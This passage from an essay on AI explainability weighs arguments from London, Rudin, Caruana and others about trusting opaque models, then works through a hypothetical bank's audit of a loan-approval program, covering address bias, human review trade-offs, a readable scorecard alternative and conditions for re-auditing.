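Philosophers disagree about whether people should rely on a system that nobody understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors regularly use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about disease have also led doctors to use treatments that didn't work. London concludes that careful tests of accuracy at a particular task can justify using an opaque system, and that insisting on explanations may deprive patients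 of a more accurate one.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) defend a related view in *Grounds for Trust*, which is about computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that people can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the code, comparing the results with measurements, testing whether the results hold when the assumptions change, and consulting the history of similar simulations and the judgement of experts.

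People usually write a simulation's equations, so physicists may have good reason to trust the simulation somewhat beyond the conditions they have tested. Nobody wrote the bank's strategy, so its auditor has less reason to trust it outside the sample.

Aspirin also differs from the bank's program in important ways. Its molecule stays the same from year to year, whereas the program changes every month. Researchers in a drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, but the bank has no such comparison for the applicants it refused.

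A model with an excellent record can still be dangerous. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. But a separate system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that sent such patients home because of the prediction would have withheld the care that made it accurate.

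More tests on old hospital records would have confirmed the rule. The researchers rejected the network because it had probably learned the same pattern, along with others nobody had noticed. They used a less accurate but readable model instead.

The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose loan officers used to approve people with old debts only after a reassuring interview. Most of these borrowers repaid, so the program learns to give old debts little weight. If the bank then drops the interviews, the program will approve people the officers would have refused. London's argument works for the bank only if the program will be used as it was tested, on similar applicants and with the same human checks.

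### When a simple model is good enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using models that people can read directly. An explanation fitted to a black box afterwards must sometimes be wrong, she argues, because if it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the original. She adds that readable models don't have to be less accurate, contrary to common belief. The difference is often negligible when the data are tables of meaningful inputs, such as incomes and debts.

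Her reason is that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. The programs that predicted rock-paper-scissors moves showed the same pattern. One of Rudin's main examples is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
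2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

In all other cases it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret, but both are right only about two times in three, so the example partly shows that nothing predicts rearrest very well. It also shows an advantage of readable rules, since anyone can see that this one treats young men differently from young women. A lender that found such a rule in its program would know it had a legal problem.

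In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box models that predicted who would repay a line of credit secured on their home. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

Her argument is weaker for pictures and speech, where a single pixel or moment of sound means little. Nobody has a readable rule that plays Go as well as KataGo. Even for tables, someone has to build the simple model and test it, because a difference that is "often negligible" may still matter for this bank's applicants. The comparison should include unusual applications, since a complex program's advantage may come from methods that fail outside the evaluator's test cases, as happened with the program that placed language models on GPUs.

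Transparency can help an auditor who has days to look for weaknesses, even though it can distract a loan officer who must decide in minutes. In the apartment experiments, participants who could read the formula caught fewer mistakes. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading that formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The experiments are therefore not clear evidence against Rudin.

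### Whether people would pass the same audit

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues ask whether people demand more of machines than of each other. Judges and loan officers give reasons for their decisions, but they can't describe what happened in their brains, and their stated reasons may not be the real ones. Zerilli and colleagues argue that reasons at roughly this level should generally be enough from a machine too.

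Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. They warn that holding algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people could reduce social welfare. Emma Young, writing about their research in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, replies that clear evidence of the algorithms' greater accuracy would do more to convince a sceptical public.

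Scrutinizing a program more closely than a person can be reasonable when the risks differ. A loan officer who dislikes a certain neighbourhood affects the applicants at one branch, and a colleague may notice. The program would apply the same bias to every applicant. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, which helps them less with machines. On the other hand, an auditor can rerun the program on a million altered applications, which would be impractical with a loan officer.

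It makes sense to hold the program and the officers to the same standard for results but check them with different methods. The auditor could give officers pairs of applications that differ only in the old address, presenting the two several weeks apart and mixed in with others. If the address changes the officers' decisions more often than the program's, returning every decision to the officers would make the problem worse. American law already requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, at least on request, whether a person or a program decided.

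### The decision on the bank's program

The bank has four options, and each needs different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Full use | The version is fixed. A random sample large enough for the stakes shows few or no mistakes. Searches that can find planted faults find no serious ones. Applicants resemble those in the tests. |
| Use with review | The failures fall in cases that the bank can pick out beforehand, and a trial shows that reviewers catch them. |
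| A simpler replacement | A readable model passes the same tests and loses little accuracy. |
| Refusal | The failures are serious and nobody can isolate them, or the auditor lacks the access to look for them, and no readable model is good enough. |

Suppose the bank receives 50,000 applications a year and the audit has produced these findings:

- The program agreed with the panel on all 300 random applications.
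- Changing applicants' first names never changed a decision.
- Replacing an old address in a poor area with one in a richer area turned a rejection into an approval in 0.2 percent of all applications.
- For some other applicants, changing the address did nothing, but copying in internal activity from someone who grew up in a richer area led to approval.
- The program still changes every month.

By the $3/n$ rule, the clean sample supports an error rate below 1 percent. But the address effect changes the decision for about 100 people a year, and 300 random tests have a 55 percent chance of missing a fault that rare. The bank now knows about those 100 people and why the program rejects them, so it can't justify full use by citing a low average error rate.

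The bank could help some of the rejected applicants by rerunning each application with a different address and having an officer decide whenever the result changes. But the inspection suggests that the program can also infer where people come from without the address. A rerun wouldn't catch those cases, and the auditor doesn't know how many there are.

The bank could instead have officers review every decision. Let $e$ be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that officers correct, and $w$ the share of right decisions that they wrongly overturn. If all mistakes are equally bad, review helps only when

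$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w$$

With $e$ at 1 percent and $c$ at 50 percent, officers do more harm than good if they wrongly overturn more than about 1 in 200 right decisions. That standard is demanding, and in the apartment experiments, people would have estimated ordinary apartments more accurately by leaving the model's predictions alone. Review works much better on a small group of doubtful cases. If 20 percent of the decisions in that group are wrong, officers who correct half of them can overturn up to one in eight right decisions before they do net harm.

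Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting officers adjust the program's decisions may therefore get them to use it, but the bank would still have to measure whether their adjustments improve the decisions.

Suppose the bank also builds a scorecard, which adds up points for income, debts and payment history and leaves out addresses, colleges and employers. On 10,000 past loans, the program correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid in 9,120 cases, and the scorecard in 9,080. Of the 400 loans on which they disagree, the program is right on 220 and the scorecard on 180. If they were equally good, a gap of at least 40 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time, so the program's advantage is probably real, but it may be smaller than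 it looks. The comparison also leaves out everyone the bank refused.

If the program's advantage holds for all applicants, the scorecard would make about 200 more mistakes a year, losing $200,000 at an average of $1,000 each. Checking each monthly version of the program on 300 new applications takes 3,600 panel judgements a year, which cost $216,000 at $60 each, not counting any searching or inspection. The bank could save most of this by keeping one version of the program, but the address problem would remain.

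On these figures, the bank should use the scorecard, provided it passes the same tests. Payment history can also reflect where someone grew up, so the auditor should still compare approval rates between groups. The bank shouldn't use the old program to choose which rejected applications to review again, because more of those reviews would then go to people from richer areas.

If the scorecard had gotten only 8,500 of the 10,000 loans right, it would make about 3,100 more mistakes a year than the program, and the bank would have good reason to retrain the program without the inputs that reveal where people come from, and audit it again. Until the program passes, loan officers should decide, unless they do worse on the same address test. If the bank had bought the program from a company that refused to let the auditor run these tests, the bank should not use it.

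The bank should write down the conditions on which its decision rests, and order a new audit if any of them changes:

- Someone changes the model, its inputs or what the bank does with its output.
- The applicants change, for example because an advertising campaign brings in many more people with several employers.
- Regular checks show too many mistakes. If an officer rechecks 100 random decisions a month and the true error rate is 1 percent, four or more mistakes should appear in only about 2 percent of months.
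- A complaint, a lawsuit or a failure at another lender reveals a kind of mistake that the audit didn't look for.
- The law or the bank's own policy changes what counts as an acceptable reason.

The bank should also set a date for a new audit in case none of these things happens. Some borrowers take years to default, so the bank may make thousands of similar loans long before a mistake in this year's approvals shows up in the repayment figures.
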